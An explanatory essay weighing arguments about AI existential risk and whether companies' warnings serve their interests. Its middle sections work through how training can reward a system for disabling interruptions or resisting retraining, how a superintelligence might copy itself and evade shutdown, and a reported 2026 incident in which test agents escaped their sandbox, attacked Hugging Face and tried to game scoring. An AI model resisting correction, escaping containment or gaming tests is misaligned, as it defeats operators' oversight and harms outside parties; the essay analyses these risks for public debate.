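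Stuart Russell answered Ng's Mars comparison in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that a closer parallel would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Companies are trying to build machines that match or exceed people, which makes the risk unlike overcrowding on Mars. Ng's comparison also assumes that such machines are far off, but AI researchers' estimates have moved closer. In a survey series that began in 2016, their median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2061 to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report.

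LeCun's objection is more technical. In lectures in 2023, he used a formula to explain why he regards language models as a dead end. If each piece of text a model produces has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and no later piece can bring it back, an answer of *n* pieces stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 pieces has a 37% chance of staying on course, and an answer of 10,000 pieces has almost no chance.

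The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption about recovery is doubtful, because a model that can run its own code and read the error message can often fix its mistake. Progress since then has also been faster than most people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with earlier forecasts and found that AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events) had all expected less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

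Todd attributes the progress to larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), more computation when answering, and software that lets a model act as an agent. Only the first is the plain scaling that LeCun criticized, so he could reply that the field is already leaving the old design behind. That would defend his forecast but weaken the reassurance he drew from it, because the additions did not bring the easy control he had promised. LeCun still considers the old design a dead end, and he left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that works on a different kind of system.

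LeCun described that kind of system in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The system would use a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, then choose the action with the lowest "cost". Engineers would write part of the cost function, including penalties for harm. He thinks such a machine would be controllable because it could only minimize the costs it was given.

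LeCun's proposal makes the objective easier to inspect than anything inside a language model, but somebody still has to specify it correctly, which is the problem that worries Russell most. Russell's example is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found he could not eat. A penalty for harming people needs a definition of harm that still works in situations its designers never imagined, and a better planner will find more of the gaps in that definition.

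The possibility that AI development will reach a dead end does not make it safe to continue either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Russell comparing reliance on the danger never materializing to "driving towards the cliff but we're bound to run out of gas".

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", the mistake of giving something a property that its kind cannot have. He argued that living things have goals because evolution made them compete to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published four months later, lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology.

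He may well be right that software wants nothing in the way an animal does, but the safety researchers' argument depends only on software having goals in a behavioural sense. A chess program, for example, has no desires, yet it will take an opponent's queen if that helps it win.

### Why would a machine resist correction?

Suppose a company trains a system to complete software jobs and scores it 1 for each finished job and 0 for each unfinished one. The system finishes 90% of the jobs it can work on undisturbed, but its operators permanently stop a fifth of all jobs before they are finished. Its average score is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A version that prevented operators from stopping jobs would average 0.90. If the system tries this during training and nothing in the score counts against it, training will reinforce the behavior, even if the system has no hatred of the operators or fear of death.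 Russell makes the same point with the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it is switched off.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "instrumental convergence" for the general idea that many different final goals give a system reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. Among these, Swoboda and colleagues list staying in operation, acquiring resources, improving one's own abilities and keeping one's goals unchanged. The last goal explains why a system might resist retraining as well as shutdown. For example, a system that aims to maximize sales can predict that a version retrained to care about customers will sell less.

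The company could add a penalty for disabling the interruption. In the example, disabling it gains the system 0.18 points per job. If the operators catch one attempt in ten, a 1-point penalty lowers the system's score by only 0.10 on average, so disabling the interruption still raises its score. The operators would have to catch more than 18% of attempts for the penalty to outweigh the gain, and a more capable system may be harder to catch.

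Another solution, proposed by Russell and three colleagues in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), is to make the machine unsure what people want. For example, a machine might consider an action with an 80% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 points on average. If the machine first lets the owner decide, and the owner stops it only in the bad case, the average is 8, so it has a reason to leave the switch alone. That reason disappears once the machine is certain what the owner wants, and if owners sometimes stop a good action by mistake, a confident machine does better by ignoring them. The paper shows that a machine won't necessarily resist being switched off, but its result is about an idealized machine, and nobody trains commercial models by writing down such a calculation.

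Geoffrey Hinton bases his concern more on how unfamiliar the situation is than on a formal argument. In September 2026, he said a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but admitted that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also thought an AI could cause chaos "just by talking to people", so keeping it away from weapons and robots would not be enough.

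Yoshua Bengio worries most about AI systems that act as well as answer questions. He partly agrees with Andreessen, since he thinks a useful AI need not have goals. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing aims of its own. He and Andreessen disagree about what companies are building, and Bengio is right about that, because AI laboratories now train agents to carry out long tasks.

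The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as that killing everyone is wrong. It would certainly know about them, but that is little evidence that it would care, since a fraudster can understand honesty without being honest.

A better objection to Russell and Bostrom is that they reason about systems that pursue one goal consistently. Training rewards behaviour rather than installing a written goal, so a real model may end up with a jumble of habits, some of them obedient. Researchers need experiments to find out how far such a model behaves like the single-minded planner in the theory.

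### Would there be time to step in?

Even if machines come to resist correction, people might stop them before they become dangerous. Steven Pinker's advice for dealing with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Richards and his co-authors thought a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would depend on people for power and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. Eric Schmidt suggested in 2016 that humans would notice a computer trying to wipe them out and turn it off, but by 2023 he thought AI did pose an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.

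Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning in three steps:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after events had passed several checkpoints.
2. These include the decision to build it, the surrender of the resources it runs on, the full automation of the economy, its access to weapons of mass destruction, and a failure to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint, people have the opportunity to intervene.

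It follows that people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

The third premise is the weak one. Swoboda and colleagues argue that a superintelligence, once it exists, could make money trading on financial markets, hack into a military network, and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. To some extent this reply is true by definition, because they define a superintelligence as far better than humans at nearly everything, including persuasion and planning. People might still be able to stop a system somewhat below that level at a late checkpoint.

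They consider the decision to build a system a more promising checkpoint, but it requires people to recognize a dangerous system in advance and then agree not to build it. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and their tools for looking inside one can give plausible but misleading explanations. No laboratory stopped when the pause letter proposed such a checkpoint.

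The number of checkpoints is less reassuring than it looks because the checks are not independent. Commercial pressure that leads a company to skip a safety test also leads it to connect the model to the internet sooner, and a model that deceives its testers may deceive the people monitoring it later. Five independent checks that each missed one dangerous system in ten would together miss only one in 100,000, but if the same cause defeats every check, having five adds little protection over having one.

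### Are human failings the real problem?

Other critics say the danger comes from people. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist, blamed many of the risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". On this view, AI does serious damage long before anyone builds a superintelligence, when developers are careless with data, users trust it too much or regulators favour their friends.

Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument as follows. AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings, so reducing those failings reduces the threat. Society has good reasons to reduce them anyway, since careless developers and regulators captured by industry also cause harm short of catastrophe. Therefore nobody needs to devote many resources to AI takeover scenarios.

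The last step is the weakest, because a good reason to improve safety practices does not make a second kind of work unnecessary. People may need to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most. For example, a programme that taught engineers to check training data for bias would not teach them how to notice a model that behaves well only during tests.

The opening premise is also doubtful, because several research groups could each publish harmless results that become dangerous when somebody combines them. If a defender counts the lack of coordination as a human failing, then every technological accident is a human failing, and the advice to reduce human failings becomes too broad to act on.

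Ordinary safety work usually corrects failings after accidents reveal them, as in LeCun's example of early cars. If the first failure caused human extinction, nobody would be left to correct it. The argument supports the product rules and audits that critics of existential-risk advocacy want, but it gives no reason to limit safety work to those measures.

### Where the two sides part

In *Why They Disagree* (2026), the business-school researchers Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to find exactly where optimists and pessimists about AI contradict each other. They used language models to extract arguments from 2018 to March 2026 transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long conversations with technologists and academics. The models broke each argument into premises and sorted these into facts about the present, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Two human reviewers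 had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments.

The podcast's guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The researchers paired the optimistic conclusions with the pessimistic ones and found a direct contradiction in 82% of 9,182 pairs. They then looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled every other point.

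| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The two sides mostly accept the same facts about today's AI and want the same outcome. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible, disagree instead about whether safety measures can keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects abilities to grow gradually, good AI systems to defend people against bad ones much as a spam filter does, and new countermeasures to follow each new threat. Yampolskiy replies that there is no second chance after extinction, and compares permanent control to a complex program that runs for a century without a bug.

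The sample is narrow, since one host chose the guests, who were speaking to entertain as well as to argue. The findings also cover only the reasons people gave, which may differ from their actual reasons. Still, the pattern fits the arguments above. Ng, LeCun and Andreessen do not think extinction would be acceptable, and Russell does not claim that today's models are superintelligent.

### What do AI researchers expect?

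AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about these forecasts since 2016. It ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It asked respondents how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without specifying a time frame. The quoted wording is from the 2023 round, as reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

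Portfolio reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. In 2023 the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can double the median from 5% to 10%. The 51% also includes everyone who answered exactly 10%, so the share would drop if the cut-off were 11%.

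The results depend on who answered. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The 51% represents about 760 researchers, fewer than 4% of those invited. Researchers who were worried may have been more likely to take part than busy sceptics. Staff at the leading companies were probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

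Self-selection can skew survey results greatly. When researchers put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk, the average answer was 50.5% before the discussion began. AI Impacts' sample is much better because it started from a list of published authors, not from people who had chosen to attend an event.

Small changes in wording also affect the answers. Respondents gave a median date of 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of all occupations, even though such machines could presumably do every job. The 2023 round had a similar gap of 69 years, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites as an example of how framing affects expert surveys. Answers about extinction vary less with wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three of the four variants of the question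 in 2023 produced a median of 5%, and the other produced 10%. But people can give consistent answers without having a good way to estimate the probability.

Respondents disagreed about the risk, with a quarter putting it at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. Hanania concluded from these figures, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that "the field can't agree on anything". That is too strong, since most respondents did not treat the risk as negligible. Ng's estimate of about 1 in 10 million over a century is a hundred thousand times lower than 1%.

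The respondents were divided on whether development should slow down. When AI Impacts asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. They were more concerned about nearer problems, with 83% considering the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, against 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry, though a researcher can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

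Agreement from AI systems does not confirm these scenarios either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models about the risk, but warns that their answers probably reflect published expert polls and developers' training choices.

### What would prove either side wrong?

Andreessen also complained that people who predict catastrophe have no testable hypothesis and cannot say what would refute them. He is nearly right about the main prediction, that AI will kill everyone. If it comes true, nobody will be left to score the forecast, and survival would hardly refute someone who put the risk at 10%. A reader who initially thinks this forecaster and Ng are equally likely to be right should raise the probability that Ng is right only from 50% to about 53% if humanity survives the forecast period. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most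 Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) put the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. Survival would count more heavily against that estimate, but would still raise the probability that Ng is right only to about 67%.

The same applies to Ng's number. He predicts a century without extinction, which is also the most likely outcome if the risk is 10%.

Another complaint is that superintelligence is too vague to test. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a critic named Fearon says that historians and theorists cannot "constructively define" something nobody can yet conceive of.

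Bostrom defines superintelligence by what it can do, and people can recognize a much stronger chess player without being able to predict that player's moves.

The steps that would lead to a catastrophe are easier to test than the catastrophe itself.

| Disputed step | Would count against the pessimists | Would count against the optimists |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves too fast for safety work to keep up | Progress stalls for years while spending keeps rising | AI systems greatly speed up AI research |
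| Trained systems break rules to reach a target | Capable agents respect limits even when breaking them would raise their score | Agents break limits, and more capable ones do so more often |
| Systems resist correction | Operators can stop and retrain each new generation | Agents disable monitoring or hide from it |
| People cannot recover from a failure | Defenders contain failures quickly, even as systems get stronger | A failure spreads faster than people can undo it |

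Both sides can explain away unwelcome test results. A pessimist can say that a well-behaved model is only pretending, but if good and bad behaviour both count as signs of danger, neither is evidence. An optimist can call every failure an ordinary bug. For the tests to be fair, each side would have to say beforehand which results would change its mind.

In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, provided some evidence on the speed of AI progress. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). This is evidence against the view that AI cannot speed up its own development. But the doubling could be the start of a runaway process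 or a gain that levels off. Anthropic also withheld the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the finding properly.

Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check, at least roughly, against events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%. The 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing much changes. The survey's examples of such an outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. But a cyberattack that caused more than $100 billion in losses would meet either definition and provide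 little evidence about the risk of extinction.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, according to the Czech press report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (SMARTmania). The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored and how to game it.

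This is close to what one would expect from Russell's argument. The agents did not need to be alive, or to dislike anyone at Hugging Face, to attack its computers in pursuit of a better result, so Andreessen's point about toasters does not rule out this kind of harm. The attack also shows that an isolated test environment, where people expect to stay in control, can fail at a leading laboratory, and that hundreds of agents can take part in the same unauthorized action.

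The attack is weaker evidence about how often agents will do this. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to attack computers, so they had reason to look for weaknesses, and an agent that handles invoices may never behave this way. Nobody can estimate a failure rate from one attack without knowing how many similar tests passed without trouble.

The attack still falls far short of an extinction threat. The agents were pursuing a test score, and the investigators reported no evidence that they sought power over people or could have kept running if people had been determined to stop them. To threaten humanity, a system would have to defeat much stronger defences, survive attempts to remove it, and either do without human labour or control the people who supply it. The attack makes the early steps of the loss-of-control scenario more credible, but only argument supports the later ones so far.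 Ng could reasonably treat the attack as a matter of cybersecurity, which he already considers a practical problem, but engineers would have to solve that problem before anyone could rely on isolation to contain a more capable system.

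## Do the warnings serve the companies that issue them?

In September 2026, Ng called extinction fears science fiction and suggested that companies spread them to gain publicity and influence over regulation. "This wave of PR has kicked up again, for probably similar purposes," he said, according to Asianet Newsable.

Critics who say AI companies profit from such warnings make three different charges. The publicity charge is that the warnings advertise the product, since software capable of wiping out humanity must also be able to do business tasks such as accounting. The regulatory-capture charge is that the warnings lead to rules that large companies can afford to follow but smaller rivals cannot, or that make it impossible to release open-weight models. The liability charge is that they lead to laws protecting developers from lawsuits they would face today. Each charge needs its own evidence,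 because a warning could bring a company publicity without changing any law, and a law that hurt small rivals could still leave every developer fully liable.

### Who made the charges?

Andreessen made the best-known version of the capture charge in his June 2023 essay. He borrowed the "Baptists and bootleggers" model, which the economist Bruce Yandle had introduced forty years earlier, and illustrated it with Prohibition. Baptists wanted the ban because they sincerely believed alcohol was ruining American society, while bootleggers wanted it because they stood to get rich selling illegal liquor (Fortune, 2023). In the AI version, the Baptists are the people who spread a "moral panic" and the bootleggers are those who take advantage of it (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Andreessen feared that large AI companies would use false claims about risk to form a government-protected cartel (The Decoder's *Will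 AI save the world?*).

The "bootleggers and Baptists" model explains how honest campaigners and self-interested firms can support the same rule without conspiring, but it is less useful for telling them apart. Andreessen wrote that anyone who receives a salary or grants to foster AI panic is probably a bootlegger, but the same standard would count fire inspectors as bootleggers because they are paid to warn people about fire hazards.

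Ng and LeCun made the charge more specific in October 2023. Ng said some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He was mainly objecting to proposals to license AI, and called the fear "a weapon for lobbyists" (LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*). LeCun named Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as the people attempting regulatory capture, in a reply to Tegmark that DailyAI reprinted. He also said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to those lobbying for a ban on open research, which made the three scientists Baptists in Andreessen's terms.

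Two years later, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI at the White House, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

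In September 2026, after Amodei and Altman had called for slower development, several investors joined the criticism of the companies' warnings. Steve Eisman, who became famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crisis, said that AI companies lacked "moats", or lasting protection from competitors, and were "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation". Michael Burry, who made a similar bet on housing, called the warnings "hype and puffery" (Goble, 2026, *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*).

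Jensen Huang of Nvidia made the liability charge the same month. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." He also said that he did not know the companies' motives.

### Which came first, the fear or the companies?

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues that if executives had invented the danger to make money, they would have started warning about it only once they had something to sell. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the risk of extinction seriously, uses this test against the publicity and capture charges, and against the claim that companies want to distract people from present harms. He links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 conversation in which Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others discussed how to deal with the danger of superintelligence.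 OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist yet, and Amodei did not work in technology. In a 2017 podcast, when he worked at OpenAI, Amodei said he mainly worked on safety and worried about how to make competing AI organisations cooperate, which is close to what he asked for in 2026.

Altman's record is similar. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He was then running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, so he had money in technology but no AI laboratory to promote.

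These dates are strong evidence that neither man made up the fear to sell a chatbot, but much weaker evidence of how their companies use it now. Someone who believed in the danger in 2013 can still prefer, in 2026, whichever safety law burdens his own company least. Altman's public position has also changed. As Hong noted, he argued that regulation would hold AI companies back before he joined Amodei's call for a slower pace.

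Colleagues at the same company can also have different aims. Alexander quotes a New Yorker report about Page Hedley, a lawyer Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. He recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. This is one person's memory of old meetings, but Brockman's later political donations fit it fairly well.

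### What do people without a stake believe?

If the warnings were a sales technique, researchers who gain nothing from AI sales should be less worried than the executives. Alexander points to the AI Impacts survey, in which respondents gave high estimates of extinction risk and 72% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. He says that most respondents were academics with no company affiliation. The survey's low response rate weakens this evidence, but a sales motive would not explain why so many academics share the concern.

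Alexander also cites Hinton and Bengio, and says neither was affiliated with a major AI company. But Hinton worked at Google until 2023, as Alexander mentions. The mistake barely weakens his argument, because Hinton became more outspoken after he quit.

Other people have given up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage their staff from talking about extinction, and he argues in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that they would not do this if they were using extinction as marketing. Discouraging staff from speaking is better evidence against the publicity charge than against the capture charge, because a company that wanted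 to use fear in its lobbying would also want to control what its employees said.

David Karpf, who studies political communication, accepts that the people giving these warnings are sincere but advises against believing them. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), he writes that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clear reasoning, and that its members have talked each other into the same extreme conclusions. He calls them ideologues. He also expected Coxon to have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week.

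Karpf has a point about independence. If ten people learned an argument from the same blog, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had reached the conclusion separately. But this hardly applies to Hinton and Bengio, who came to the view late in long academic careers, and it probably doesn't apply to most of the researchers in the survey. Where people picked up a belief also doesn't settle whether it is true. Karpf and Alexander disagree about the danger, but they agree that the people warning about it are sincere.

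### Is extinction good advertising?

A sincere warning can still sell the product. Karpf describes another cycle of marketing hype as a by-product of the warnings, and mentions Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine's frequent remark that technology powerful enough to end the world makes a very good sales pitch. Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman who takes the danger seriously, similarly argues that by predicting vast job losses, Altman tells every investor "that they cannot afford to miss this" (Kinzinger, *AI Could Be Dangerous*).

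Investors do not seem to have minded the warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion in September 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) put Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public later that autumn. But these valuations do not show that the warnings attracted investors, because both companies were also releasing stronger models, which is a more obvious reason to buy shares. The natural test would compare how a company's share price moved just after a warning with how similar companies' prices moved. Nobody could do that in September because neither company's shares traded on a stock exchange yet.

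The publicity also hurts the companies. By the November election, two thirds of American voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities had voted to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed data centres in their area, mainly because of the environment and their quality of life, so Kinzinger probably goes too far in tracing much of the anger about data centres to the industry's own frightening predictions. Still, companies that need permission to build data centres have good reason not to frighten the people who live nearby.

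The heads of the largest technology companies mostly did not use warnings of extinction as advertising. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed the worry when WIRED asked him about it in June 2023, and a year later Musk was still the only head of a technology giant who said openly that AI might wipe out humanity. Companies like Microsoft may have needed the attention less than a young laboratory looking for investors. But if such warnings reliably helped sell software, more of the large companies would have tried them.

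So the publicity charge is plausible as a description of a side effect. As an explanation of why the warnings exist, it does badly.

### Which laws did the companies want?

The charge of regulatory capture has historical precedent. Large Chicago meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. When Congress extended inspection in 1906, they got the Treasury to keep paying for it, while smaller competitors had to meet the same standards. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026) uses this history to attack the AI companies. The piece is openly partisan, but the mechanism it describes is real. If an annual safety audit cost $10 million, it would take 0.05% of sales at a company that sells $20 billion a year and half the sales of a start-up that sells $20 million.

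A company hoping to benefit in this way should support strict rules that also bind its smaller rivals, but OpenAI's early lobbying looks different. In September 2022 it sent European officials a white paper arguing that GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT's first model, was not in itself a high-risk system under the planned AI Act. Time magazine revealed the paper in June 2023, a month after Altman had asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models. If OpenAI had wanted costly rules to keep small rivals out, it should have welcomed the high-risk label. A company frightened of its own technology might also be expected to accept the label, although the Act's high-risk category mostly covered uses such as hiring, not loss of control. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI supported regulation in general but did not want to bear the cost of complying with it.

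OpenAI's licensing proposal was also narrower than Ng's criticism suggests. In May 2023 the company's leaders wrote that start-ups and open-source projects should be able to build models below a high capability threshold without licences or audits. This would have exempted most small developers, but an open-weight project that matched the most capable models would have needed permission to continue.

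California's SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic AI risks that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, is a better test because companies had to take a position on specific legislation. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it exempted nearly every start-up.

| Company or person | Position on SB 1047 in 2024 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it and asked for federal rules instead |
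| Anthropic | Asked for weaker enforcement before any harm occurs, then said the benefits "likely outweigh its costs" |
| Google and Meta | Opposed it |
| Elon Musk, owner of the AI company xAI | Supported it |
| Andreessen's investment firm | Opposed it |

Of the three leading laboratories, only Anthropic came close to supporting the bill, and only after the legislature had made changes that reduced Anthropic's own exposure. If safety laws were a way to entrench the leading laboratories, OpenAI and Google should have strongly supported it too. Anthropic appears to want some regulation and to bargain over the terms.

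Anthropic went further in 2025 and endorsed a milder California law, SB 53. When Sacks accused the company of harming start-ups, Amodei replied that the law exempts businesses with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). The exemption is a good answer to Sacks but not a full answer to LeCun, because a safety law can also favour closed models through the duties it imposes. Meta, which released open-weight models, was far above the revenue limit. A rule requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model would be easy for Anthropic, which keeps its models on servers it controls, but impossible for a developer that had published its weights.

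OpenAI had changed course by September 2026. The day after Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, published an essay that called for mandatory national regulation and endorsed four California bills. "The AI policy window is open, for now," he wrote. "We intend to use it." Malone News treats this as proof of opportunism, but the timing doesn't prove that, because lobbyists usually act when they think they can win, as environmental groups do after an oil spill.

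*National Review*'s editors were suspicious because they saw Amodei and Altman as "early movers" who would benefit if the government turned them into "virtual utilities" (The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*). The two could benefit even if neither intends to. A limit on the pace of all frontier AI development would make it harder for followers to overtake the leaders, and licensing tends to suit companies that already have lawyers and test results.

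### Who would do the inspecting?

The newest version of the regulatory capture charge concerns who would test the models. On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a second essay on pacing and proposed that government agencies, or outside organisations they license, should test frontier models. Under his proposal, the government could block the training or internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release. Hot Air objects that the likely testers belong to a movement connected to Anthropic by money, family and friendship, and that Anthropic would therefore in effect be regulating its competitors.

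Anthropic and its circle have close ties to these organisations, but Hot Air exaggerates when it says they have direct control. The foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has long been one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. When it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Amodei, then at OpenAI, advised the foundation and shared a house with its executive director, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Moskovitz later invested in Anthropic.

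Other funding for AI safety is harder to connect to an AI company's interests. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Publishing the pause letter would have been odd if the institute were acting for an AI company, because the letter asked AI labs to pause training more powerful systems.

A conflict of interest among inspectors would matter even if the danger is real. Accountants face the same problem when they are paid by the client they audit. Legislators could bar inspectors from holding shares in the companies they test or taking grants from those companies' major investors, and could have the agency, rather than each company, choose the inspectors. A company that wanted honest testing should have no trouble accepting these rules, so its response would be some evidence of whether it does.

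### Do they want to escape lawsuits?

Huang thinks existing American laws on product liability and unauthorised access to computers are enough to deal with AI. "Apply that first," he told CBS (CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). He suspects that companies asking for a new regime for AI want it to replace their current liability.

This could happen in at least two ways. Congress could exempt developers from liability for harm a model causes after passing an approved test, or it could pass a weak federal law that overrides stricter state ones. Neither CBS nor Hong reports Huang giving an example of a company asking for either.

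New safety duties can also make a developer easier to sue. If the law requires a test and a company skips it, a victim's lawyer no longer has to persuade the court that a careful company would have done the test. That is one reason a developer worried about lawsuits might prefer no law at all. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general sue over catastrophic harms, and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI's opposition fits Huang's belief that companies dislike liability, but not his claim that they use safety laws to get rid of it.

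The liability charge is therefore the weakest of the three on current evidence, but it is the easiest to confirm. Huang will be proved right if the companies start asking for immunity in exchange for audits.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told CNBC that he did not think the September warnings were "self-interested" (Financial Express). His opinion is weak evidence because he runs an AI business himself.

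### What do the critics have to lose?

Demand for Nvidia's chips, which power most of the leading models, had raised the company's value to $5.3 trillion when Huang spoke to CBS. A slowdown in frontier training could reduce that demand. Huang also objects to the American ban on selling Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, and people who fear powerful AI often want to keep that ban. When CBS asked why Americans should trust him on safety, he replied that Nvidia's success depends on products being safe, which is the same answer Amodei could give.

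Huang's statement that there is a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 is more confident than any evidence allows. It is also the most convenient answer for someone selling chips. But he has not simply said whatever suits him, since he disagreed with Trump's description of the fears as a "hoax" even though he needs the administration's permission to sell in China (NDTV Profit's *AI Doomsday By 2030?*, 2026).

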